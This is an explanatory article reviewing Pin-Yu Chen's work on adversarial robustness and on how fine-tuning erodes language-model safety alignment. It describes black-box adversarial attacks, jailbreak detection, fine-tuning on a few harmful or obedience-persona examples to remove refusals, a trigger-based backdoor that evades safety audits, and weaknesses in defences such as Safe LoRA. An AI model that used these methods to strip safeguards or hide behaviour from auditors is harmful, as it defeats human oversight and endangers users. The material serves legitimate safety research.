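# Pin-Yu Chen on adversarial robustness and how fine-tuning weakens the safety of language models

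## Who Pin-Yu Chen is and what he means by trustworthy AI

Pin-Yu Chen is a computer scientist who studies how machine-learning systems fail when people deliberately attack them. He is a principal research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's profile, *Pin-Yu Chen*, also lists him as chief scientist of IBM's AI research collaboration with Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) and as a principal investigator on the lab's projects. He received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2016 and the Computers and Thought Award from the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2023. His books include *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning* (2022), written with Cho-Jui Hsieh, and a 2025 textbook on foundation models, written with Sijia Liu.

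"Trustworthy AI" is a loose term, which Chen (2021) split into fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency for a conference talk. Most of his own research is on adversarial robustness, which is how well a model behaves on the worst inputs an adversary can choose, as opposed to typical inputs. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) describes the field as the study of worst-case performance for the sake of safety and reliability. The idea developed around image classifiers, and Chen later applied it to language models.

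### Three early studies of image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model makes a mistake. For example, adding noise too faint for a person to notice can change a classifier's answer for a photograph. In the simplest case, the attacker has the model's weights and computes a gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to make the wrong answer more likely. Companies that sell image recognition online usually keep the weights private, which might seem to protect their models.

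Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, showed that it protects rather little. ZOO, short for "zeroth order optimization", estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs alone. The attacker raises one pixel value by a tiny amount h, queries the model, lowers the same value by h, queries again, and divides the difference by 2h:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is a score that falls as the image gets closer to fooling the classifier, and eᵢ selects a single pixel value. An image for Inception-v3, a large classifier of the time, has 268,203 values, so one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. The team therefore adjusted only 128 values in each round, searched at first for a coarse noise pattern that they could enlarge to full size, and on hard images concentrated on the regions where earlier changes had been largest.

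On two sets of small images, handwritten digits and low-resolution photographs, ZOO always succeeded when the attacker would accept any wrong label, and succeeded in about 97 to 99% of attempts when the attacker wanted a particular one. The rival approach, which trains a substitute model and reuses attacks on it against the original, produced the particular label in at most 27% of attempts. Against Inception-v3, ZOO fooled the classifier on 88.9% of 150 images, taking about 20 minutes per image. The team also altered a picture that the model had labelled "bagel" with 97% confidence so that the model labelled it "grand piano", a label to which it had originally given 0.0006% confidence.

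The bagel attack took 20,000 rounds and more than four hours. At two queries for each of 128 values a round, that is about five million queries, which a commercial service might well notice or charge for. ZOO also needs the model's confidence scores, not just its label. Researchers soon overcame both limits. In his lecture slides *Holistic Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning*, Chen (2021) credits a successor called AutoZOOM with saving millions of queries and lists several later attacks that need only the label.

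An attack can prove that a model is fragile, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better one may exist. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a group that included Chen, wanted a measure that did not depend on any particular attack. They looked for a lower bound: a size of change below which no alteration whatever can flip the answer. For an image x₀ that the model assigns to class c, their bound is

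β = min over j ≠ c of [f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)] / L_j

The numerator is the lead of the winning class over a rival class j. L_j is the steepest rate at which that lead can shrink near the image. If "bagel" leads "piano" by 6 points and the lead can shrink by at most 3 points per unit of change, no change smaller than 2 units can switch the label to "piano". The steepest rate is hard to compute exactly for a large network. To calculate their score, CLEVER, the group therefore samples gradients at random points around the image and estimates the maximum with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

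Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and he built a case in which the estimate is badly wrong. In his example, a step placed in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The combined function is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, even though it is still highly sensitive to its input. Researchers call this gradient masking. O'Reilly's announcement of a talk by Chen advertised using CLEVER to score a model before and after adding a defence. Gradient masking matters especially for this use, because a defence that merely flattened the gradients would raise the score.

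*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which Chen also co-wrote, addressed the problem by replacing such a rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This works when the evaluator knows the rounding step is there, as Goodfellow had already granted. He objected that CLEVER gives no warning when the evaluator doesn't know, and he seems to be right about that. CLEVER provides useful evidence about a model's robustness but does not certify it.

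The third study tested whether image classifiers had become more fragile as they became more accurate. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), including Chen, attacked 18 models built for ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, and measured how much distortion each attack needed. AlexNet, from 2012, was the hardest to fool and labelled 56.9% of images correctly, while NASNet, from 2017, was the easiest to fool and labelled 82.7% correctly. Among the models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the distortion needed fell linearly with the logarithm of the error rate. Each halving of the error rate lowered the distortion needed, measured as the largest change to any pixel, by about 0.02, or roughly 60% of what AlexNet could withstand.

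That line was fitted to only six of the 18 models, however. One small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, had about the same low accuracy as AlexNet (59.1%) but was more vulnerable on every measure, and the study concluded that a network's design mattered more than its size. The study therefore strongly supports the slogan on Chen's 2021 slides, "Accuracy ≠ Adversarial Robustness", because it shows that two models with similar accuracy can differ widely in robustness. It gives weaker support to the claim that gaining accuracy means losing robustness, which is how Chen's book with Hsieh frames the matter. TechTalks (2023) quotes the book on an "undesirable trade-off" between the two.

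### Inspection and repair

Because a good test score can hide a fragile model, researchers have to test for fragility. In 2021 Chen drew up a checklist for anyone who wants to publish a defence, and it appears in the panel slides *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024). The checklist, which includes a box reading "There is no free lunch", covers whether the defence has faced strong attacks by an adversary who can see the whole model, whether it merely obscures the gradients, and whether accuracy on ordinary inputs has dropped. The check for obscured gradients is another form of Goodfellow's objection.

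In *AI Maintenance* (2023), Chen and his IBM colleague Payel Das extend the same attitude from research papers to products. They ask why cars need regular inspection and AI systems do not. Their proposed "AI model inspector" first tests a model, using both fixed datasets and newly generated inputs that search for failures. It then repairs the problems, for instance by retraining the model or replacing a component, and runs the same checklist again. They insist that this must be continuous, because a model can be "fixed but broken again later" when new data arrives and the developer updates it, so earlier test results no longer apply. Chen and others published a clear example in the same year, showing that fine-tuning can remove a language model's refusals.

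Chen and Das also propose six levels of robustness, modelled on the levels of driving automation. Level 0 is ordinary training. A level 1 model copes with natural changes in its data, such as traffic signs against unfamiliar skies. Level 2 means robustness to the worst case of a single risk, level 3 to several risks, and level 4 to every known risk. At level 5 the system also follows human values and can add new protections by itself. A fixed benchmark is probably enough to test for level 1, but the inspector has to probe the model actively to test for level 2 and above.

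The car comparison is easy to grasp, but it overstates how much an inspection can catch. Unlike a brake pad, an attacker can read about a defence and design around it, and even level 4 covers only the risks that somebody has already thought of. Chen and Das offer a conceptual pipeline with two illustrations, one on hidden backdoors and one on abnormal inputs, but they do not report a trial of the whole scheme.

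Chen put the point more bluntly in *Can we trust the machines?*, an interview with Sascha Brodsky on IBM's own website. He recalled the bagel and the piano and said that such fragility "doesn't disappear with size; it just becomes harder to detect." He holds companies responsible for the decisions made by any AI they use, and he would keep generative models away from loan approvals and sentencing, where the same case should always get the same result. He also wants models that can express uncertainty, and complains that training rewards them for guessing. Brodsky, a staff writer for Chen's employer, does not press him on these opinions, but they fit his research, which also puts reliability under bad conditions ahead of performance under good ones.

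### Safety as a hypothesis test

Safety alignment is training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an aligned model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

Chen wrote *Computational Safety for Generative AI* alone in 2025 and revised it for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML (Chen, 2026). In it, he treats jailbreaks and malicious training instructions as old problems under new names, pairing the first with adversarial examples and the second with poisoned data. He argues that researchers don't need to build safeguards from scratch.

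He opens the paper by saying that leading models have reached a plateau on standard capability benchmarks because they share similar data and designs, so safety is becoming what sets them apart. The claim about capability has not held up. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI (September 2026), in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", reported 97.6% on a revised version of that tier. Scores do flatten once models approach full marks, but their ability can keep improving beyond what the test measures. The framework does not depend on a plateau in capability, and if anything, rapid progress makes reliable safety tests more urgent.

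The framework comes from statistics. A hypothesis test compares two statements that cannot both be true, and Chen defines computational safety as the set of safety problems that fit this form. His main example is detecting jailbreaks. The null hypothesis is that a prompt is legitimate, and the alternative is that it is an attempt to get past the model's safeguards. The detector computes a number, called the test statistic, from the prompt and compares it with a threshold. In Gradient Cuff, a detector that Chen helped to design, the number reflects how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes when small random noise is added to the prompt. If the number is above the threshold, the detector rejects the null hypothesis and blocks the prompt.

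Two rates describe how well this works. The true positive rate is the share of malicious prompts that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it rejects. Lowering the threshold in this example raises both. The operator can run the detector on harmless prompts and set the threshold so that it rejects, say, 5% of them.

Whether blocking 5% of harmless prompts is tolerable depends on how rare jailbreaks are, which neither rate measures. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak and the detector catches 90% of them. Out of 100,000 prompts, it blocks 90 of the 100 jailbreaks and 4,995 harmless requests, so about 98% of the prompts it blocks are harmless. Chen also counts a model as a failure if it refuses too many ordinary requests.

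### The problem of judges

Calculating both rates requires knowing which prompts and answers are really harmful. This was easy in the bagel example because the picture showed a bagel, but harm in a conversation depends on context, and Chen concedes that one usually cannot define it in clear mathematical terms. His framework therefore needs a judge, a rule or model whose labels of "safe" or "unsafe" for a prompt or answer are used in place of the truth. Formally, the judge takes a prompt and an answer and returns 0 or 1.

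The simplest judge counts an answer as a refusal if it contains words such as "Sorry", so it misses a jailbreak that makes the model give dangerous instructions in an apologetic tone. Using a second language model as the judge allows context to be taken into account, but that model has its own biases and its reasons are hard to check. Chen acknowledges all these problems and calls the accuracy of judges an important topic, but places it outside the scope of his paper.

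This is a large omission because a judge can affect the same piece of work at several points. In Chen's account of Gradient Cuff, keyword matching determines whether the model has refused, and the result is used to compute the test statistic. In his comparison of defences, a model called Llama Guard 2 determines whether an attack has succeeded, and GPT-4 compares the quality of the answers. The measured success rate therefore depends partly on the judge. If the detector and the evaluation make the same mistakes, for example on apologetic answers, the figures will not show them.

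Chen has helped to measure bias in language models that judge answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, listed 12 biases and tested six popular models for them. Its method, CALM, gives the judge a question and the answers to it, then changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the verdict changes. Another language model makes many of the changes, such as padding one answer or adding an invented book citation. Other changes add a statement to the judge's instructions, such as that 90% of people prefer a particular answer or that its writer loves pasta. Some models did well overall, but significant biases remained on certain tasks.

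These results do not translate directly into an error rate for safety judges. Ten of the 12 tests asked the judge to choose between two answers, while a safety judge normally labels one answer at a time, and the questions came mainly from mathematics, science and general preference data. The results do show that irrelevant details can change a model's verdict, and someone writing jailbreaks can add such details. For most of the biases, CALM measures whether a judge is consistent, so it would not detect a judge that calls the same harmful answer safe every time. Catching that error requires labels from another source, usually people, but Ye and colleagues designed CALM to work without human evaluators because human evaluation is expensive and subjective.

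## How fine-tuning weakens safety alignment

Language models often stop refusing harmful requests after a company fine-tunes them for its own work, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks change a model's input, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself, and a customer can weaken its safety by accident. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and Tinghao Xie led the work, and Chen is the fourth of the paper's seven authors, who came from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford.

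### The experiment

The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta has released. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they uploaded training data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where they controlled only the number of epochs, or passes over the data. For Llama-2, they updated all the weights themselves.

To measure safety before and after fine-tuning, the researchers wrote or collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, from malware and fraud to political campaigning. They left out some prohibited uses, such as medical diagnosis, because the original models already complied with most of those requests. Given the company's policy and the instruction, GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. It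 counts serious breaches of company policy, and the team acknowledged that it does not measure how much damage an answer could do in practice.

Each training example consists of a system prompt s (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user's message u, and the answer a that the customer wants. If θ stands for the aligned model's weights and Δθ for the change to them, fine-tuning looks for the change that minimises

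Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the changed model gives the wanted answer, so the sum shrinks as the wanted answers become more likely. The sum runs only over the customer's examples. Two changes that fit those examples equally well give the same sum, even if one leaves the refusals intact and the other erases them, because no term measures how the model responds to harmful requests outside the data. If the data pairs harmful requests with compliant answers, giving up the refusals directly lowers the sum. Minimising the sum can therefore make a model less safe, but the formula doesn't predict how much safety the model will lose, so the team had to measure it.

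### Harmful, obedient and harmless training data

They first fine-tuned the models on 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful requests with compliant answers, drawn from a public collection of dialogues in which people had tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Five epochs of training on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five updates to its weights. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had not simply memorised answers. The team concluded that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

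Since a provider can screen training data for harmful content, the team next wrote ten examples that contained none. Some gave the model a new, obedient persona, and others taught it to promise compliance before answering a harmless request. After ten epochs of training on these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. The team also used the persona when testing the models. It had not worked on the original models, so the increase came from the training. Still, the 87.3% rate applies to an attacker who uses the persona, and an ordinary user of the same model might see a lower rate.

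The last experiments tested benign fine-tuning, in which a user with no harmful intent trains a model on ordinary data. The team used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images. The harmfulness rates rose in every case, though by much less than with the attack data.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
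|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the team kept the same before and after training.

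The harm from fine-tuning on benign data depended on the training settings. For Llama-2 on Alpaca, larger learning rates and smaller batches, both of which make training less stable, generally did more harm. More epochs did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate on Alpaca was 31.8% after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five, so the figure people usually quote is the highest. Even the lowest is about four times the rate before fine-tuning. The team suspected that longer training had made the model worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety was weaker.

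The team also used a much cruder judge, which counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 11.2% to 44.6% after one epoch on Alpaca, and from 4.6% to 77.0% after training on ten harmful examples. The rates differ between the two judges, but both increases are large under either one.

### Three remedies and their limits

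One defence is to screen the training data. Three existing moderation tools flagged between 4% and 17% of the requests in the 100 harmful examples, and between 17% and 27% of the answers. OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data blocked none of the examples. GPT-4, using the team's scoring instructions, flagged all 100, which shows that much better screening was possible in 2023. But GPT-4 and the other tools all missed the ten obedience examples, and benign fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful to flag. Screening also requires the provider to inspect its customers' data, which may be confidential.

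A provider could instead add safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, to whatever the customer uploads. Adding 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding ten to the obedience examples cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%. The effect was smaller for Alpaca, where 250 safety examples cut the rate from 31.8% to 21.8% and 1,000 cut it to 22.1%. The rate never returned to its starting level. OpenAI can add safety examples to every job on its own servers, but somebody who has downloaded Llama-2 can leave them out.

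The third option is to audit each fine-tuned model and withhold those that fail, similar to the repeated inspections Chen and Das had proposed earlier in 2023. An attacker can evade an audit with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 safety examples that did not. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test, close to the original 1.8%, but 63.3% when the trigger was added. Audits are therefore reasonable protection against accidents, since honest customers have no reason to plant a backdoor, but poor protection against attackers.

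### Licences, liability and open models

Qi and colleagues also suggested that licences for open models could require developers to pass safety checks before releasing a fine-tuned version, or to mix safety data into their training. They conceded that such terms are hard to enforce against an adversary. They also pointed to a gap in US proposals at the time to test models before deployment and then license them, since such tests provide little evidence about the versions that customers later make.

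If a customer's fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards and someone is harmed, the fine-tuning may break the causal link between the harm and the company that built the model. The team thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable under the law at the time. They gave the example of an education company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren. They thought the company should invest as much in safety as the original developer did, rather than rely on the original model's refusals.

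Chen and his six co-authors turned the findings into recommendations for policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). They asked that providers warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. They also wanted governments to encourage companies to share their safety tools, so that customers could restore lost safeguards, and to give legal protection to researchers who responsibly report weaknesses.

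Their most contentious point concerned open and closed models. Policymakers were considering limits on the release of model weights, partly for safety reasons. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), Peter Henderson, one of the paper's two senior authors, replied that the risks of a closed model with a fine-tuning service are closer to those of an open one. That seems right for the models he and his co-authors tested. The 2024 brief goes further by claiming that customising closed models brings "the same risks" as customising open ones. This is too strong, because a company that runs the training can screen data, add safety examples, monitor use and shut off access, and it can do none of this once the weights are public. The 2023 paper itself says that closed models have more options for protection.

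The team told OpenAI about the results before publication and expected that it might add protections, but the paper doesn't name any specific change. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), by July 2025 Anthropic offered fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, and Google offered it for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both with safety measures in place. DeepSeek and Meta had released the weights of their leading models without any safeguards designed to resist tampering. This suggests that the gap between open and closed models remained.

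### Later tests with harmful data

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 are now very old models, and their successors have had far more safety training, but the claim about harmful data has held up well. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), none of whom worked on the 2023 paper, tested 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and each of nine attacks, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This rules out attacks that succeed only by badly damaging the model's general abilities.

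They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74, and the average after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data was 0.82. Size did not protect models in a smaller trial, where a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93.

The number 21 needs some discounting. It includes base models, which had not been through the later training that teaches a chat model to refuse, and a Mistral chat model that already scored 0.64 before any attack. On the other hand, it also includes five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had specially hardened, and those gave way too. The most resistant of them had a worst-case score only 0.12 lower than the ordinary version, and its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 instead of 0.45 before anyone attacked it. (More recent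 attempts at a remedy come up in the next section.)

All these models have public weights, so the results provide little evidence about the fine-tuning services for today's strongest closed models, where the provider controls the training and can refuse a job.

### Later tests with harmless data

The evidence on benign fine-tuning is more mixed. Several studies have reproduced the basic effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that training Llama-2 and Mistral models on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code raised their share of harmful answers, and that adding some harmful examples raised it further. Hossain and colleagues also found that harmless data did damage, but much less than malicious attacks did. They picked the most damaging configuration in both cases, and the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored only 0.35 on average after benign fine-tuning, compared with 0.85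 after malicious attacks.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), by Guo, Xiaoyi Chen of Indiana University and colleagues, reused the harmful instructions from the 2023 project with a newer judge. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five epochs on 100 Alpaca examples raised its share of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, the share after the same 100 examples was 2.4%, lower than before training.

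The training that produced the 75.4% figure also lowered the model's score on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training on 5,000 examples lowered it to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Few customers would deploy a model in that state. But safety also fell sharply in a model that kept most of its ability. After training on 100 examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 69.7% on MMLU, down from 74.3%, while its share of unsafe answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Using LoRA doesn't guarantee safety either. With 5,000 examples, it left Llama's MMLU score nearly intact at 65.3%, but 44.8% of the model's answers were unsafe.

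Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), of Canada's National Research Council, argued in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas a real customer chooses whatever makes the model best at the task. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models with LoRA for five epochs on five harmless datasets, trying four settings for each combination of model and dataset. Four of the datasets had answers they could mark as right or wrong, and the fifth was Alpaca. After every epoch, they asked each model 1,840 safety questions from four benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to label the answers.

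Harm generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell. Task accuracy usually kept improving until the last epoch, so a customer would normally choose a late version, by which time much of the increase in harm had reversed. The team could not explain the recovery. The table gives the percentage of answers labelled harmful before training and for the most accurate version of each model.

| Model | Before | School maths | Science reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no reading questions |
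|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Harm rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. Apart from the two Qwen results on multiple-choice science, no increase exceeded eight percentage points. Those two results are misleading. Training on one-letter answers had led the models to reply in much the same way to everything, including the safety questions, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe even though they contained no dangerous instructions. The 2023 results probably do not have this flaw, since Qi and colleagues checked that their fine-tuned models could still write good answers and do ordinary tasks.

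The results also depended on the choice of benchmark and judge, so a study using only one of each could honestly have reported that safety improved or that it declined. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. When the team replaced Llama Guard with a judge that checks only for compliance, the smallest Llama model trained on Alpaca seemed to get less safe over the five epochs, whereas Llama Guard's labels had shown it improving.

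Some of the variation also comes from the data. *DataShield* (2026) ranked harmless examples by how far each one would push a model's internal state towards compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples left models safer than before, whereas fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked seriously damaged their safety. Guo and colleagues used a different ranking, which was less effective. Fine-tuning the standard Llama model on their 100 lowest-risk Alpaca examples still led to 52.7% unsafe answers, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. Careful selection can reduce the harm, but it is less clear that a customer can rely on selection to prevent it.

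## Why safety is lost in fine-tuning, and methods to keep it

The 2023 experiments showed that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but they didn't show why so little is enough. Chen has since co-written three papers on the causes, which look at the model's weights, the data used to align it, and the mathematics of training. He has also helped design several remedies. Other researchers have tested the best known, Safe LoRA, with mixed results.

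### How far the weights can move

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, changed the weights of four open chat models at random and measured how much change the models could take before they stopped refusing. For a random direction d, they calculated

f(α) = S(θ + α·d)

Here θ is the aligned weights, and S is the percentage of 80 harmful requests that the model answers without a stock refusal phrase. The team scaled d to the size of the weights in each layer, so α = 0.5 means a change half as large as the weights.

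All four models kept refusing while α was small, and then S jumped almost in a single step. The team called the flat region a "safety basin". General ability instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. When the team fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, each epoch moved the weights further from their starting point until they left the basin. When the team added 100 safe examples, the weights stayed inside the basin and the model kept refusing.

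The basin describes the loss of safety better than it explains it, because fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. Peng and colleagues point out that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path that training takes. A wide basin in random directions is therefore weak evidence of how far a model can safely move along that path. Similarly, image classifiers often tolerate a lot of random noise but fail on a tiny amount of noise chosen to fool them.

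This matters for the team's safety score, VISAGE, which averages 100 − S over random changes with α between −0.5 and 0.5. They propose using it to predict the risk of fine-tuning beforehand, but they compared only two models after fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna, another open chat model, scored 73.3. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. The score ranked them correctly, but both models became very unsafe. The score also depends heavily on the system prompt. Removing the default prompt from one Mistral model cut its score from 74.1 to 20.8.

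Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 work, offered another explanation with Panda and other colleagues, not including Chen. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) argued that alignment mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. A model that starts with "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse, so safety training can succeed by teaching little more than the opening. Fine-tuning then only has to change the opening for the rest of a harmful answer to follow. The group found that penalising changes to the first tokens during fine-tuning made refusals more durable. Their account is compatible with the safety basin, and it also explains why a handful of examples can do so much damage, which the basin doesn't.

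### Alignment data that resembles the customer's data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, including Chen, looked for a cause in the original alignment data. They suspected that refusals are more fragile when a model learned them from data similar to the data later used to fine-tune it. Companies rarely publish their alignment data, so the team aligned its own models, starting from Llama-2 base models that had no safety training.

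They had about 7,800 harmful prompts with answers from Llama-2's chat version. For each fine-tuning task, they ranked these examples by how similar a model's internal representations of them were to its representations of the task data. They then aligned one model on the most similar examples, one on the least similar and one on a random selection, and fine-tuned all three on the task.

Low similarity usually helped, but only slightly. With 5,000 safety examples, the smaller Llama-2 model gave unsafe answers to about 7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, that rose to 44.7% for the model aligned on similar data and 39.7% for the one aligned on dissimilar data, a difference of five points. Using all the safety examples kept the rate lower than either, at 32.3%.

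The gaps were often wider for the larger, 13-billion-parameter model. On a dialogue-summarising task, its rates were 80.3% and 70.0%. But the models aligned on similar data were already less safe before fine-tuning, by about six points on average across the four tasks, so fragility cannot explain the whole gap.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider could compare a customer's data with the alignment data of several models and fine-tune the model whose alignment data overlaps least with the customer's. They also recommend keeping alignment data private, since an attacker could use it to design a more damaging dataset. Both suggestions seem sensible as small additions to other safeguards.

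### What the theory proves

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed two strategies for keeping a model safe. One is to mix safety examples into the training and minimise

loss on the customer's data + λ × loss on the safety data

A larger λ gives safety more weight. Because the original alignment data may be secret, the safety data can be a substitute. The main assumptions are that the model's log-probabilities are bounded and that the model is flexible enough to learn each set of desired answers exactly. The theory then puts an upper limit on the loss of safety, which falls as λ rises and as the substitute data gets closer to the original. The loss of capability is at most

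λ × Σ D(x) · KL(x)

The sum covers only prompts x that appear in both the safety data and the customer's data. D(x) is how common a prompt is in the safety data, and KL(x) measures how much its answers differ between the two datasets. If a customer trains a model to edit code, and the safety data consists of requests for weapons and malware, the datasets may share almost no prompts, in which case the limit will be close to zero.

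The other strategy needs no safety data and keeps the fine-tuned weights within a distance ε of the aligned ones. If the alignment loss can change by at most L per unit of distance, it can rise by at most L × ε. If the task loss changes smoothly near the aligned weights, fine-tuning can improve capability more where that loss falls steeply and curves gently, provided that ε is large enough.

The word "fundamental" in the title is too strong for these results. They are upper limits, so they show how large a loss could be, but not that a loss must occur. When the datasets share no prompts, the limit on lost capability is zero for every λ. According to the theory, the trainer could then raise λ as far as needed to protect safety without the customer losing any capability.

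The experiments do not settle the question either. Chen and colleagues used Orca, a general collection of instructions and answers, as their alignment data, and measured how well models predicted those answers, not whether they refused harmful requests. The results fit the theory. Models trained on code edits, which overlap little with Orca, lost the least capability, and limiting how far fine-tuning could move the model preserved performance on the alignment data but reduced task performance more. But the experiments tested a conflict between two kinds of instructions, and refusals may behave differently.

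### Safe LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a trainable update to each frozen weight matrix, ΔW = A·Bᵀ, where A and B are long, thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A and B have eight columns each, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Safe LoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, developed with Chen, corrects these updates after training. It needs no extra data, only the weights of the model before and after its original alignment, which developers of open models often publish. For each layer, the method works as follows:

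1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones to get V, the change that alignment made.
2. Use V to build a projection matrix, C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and multiply the update by it. This keeps only the part of ΔW that lies in the directions of V.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and C·ΔW, which is 1 if the projection changed nothing and lower if it removed a lot.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, use C·ΔW. Otherwise, keep the original update.

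As a two-dimensional example, suppose alignment moved the weights in the direction (1, 0) and fine-tuning produced the update (0.6, 0.8). The update's projection onto the alignment direction is (0.6, 0), and its cosine similarity to the update is 0.6. Because this is below a threshold of 0.7, Safe LoRA replaces the update with the projection. This discards the second component, 0.8, which may have carried most of what the model learned about the customer's task.

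A weakness of the method is that it checks whether an update lies along the alignment direction, but not which way it points. In the example, the update (−1, 0) directly reverses alignment, but projecting it changes nothing, so its similarity is 1 and the method leaves it unchanged.

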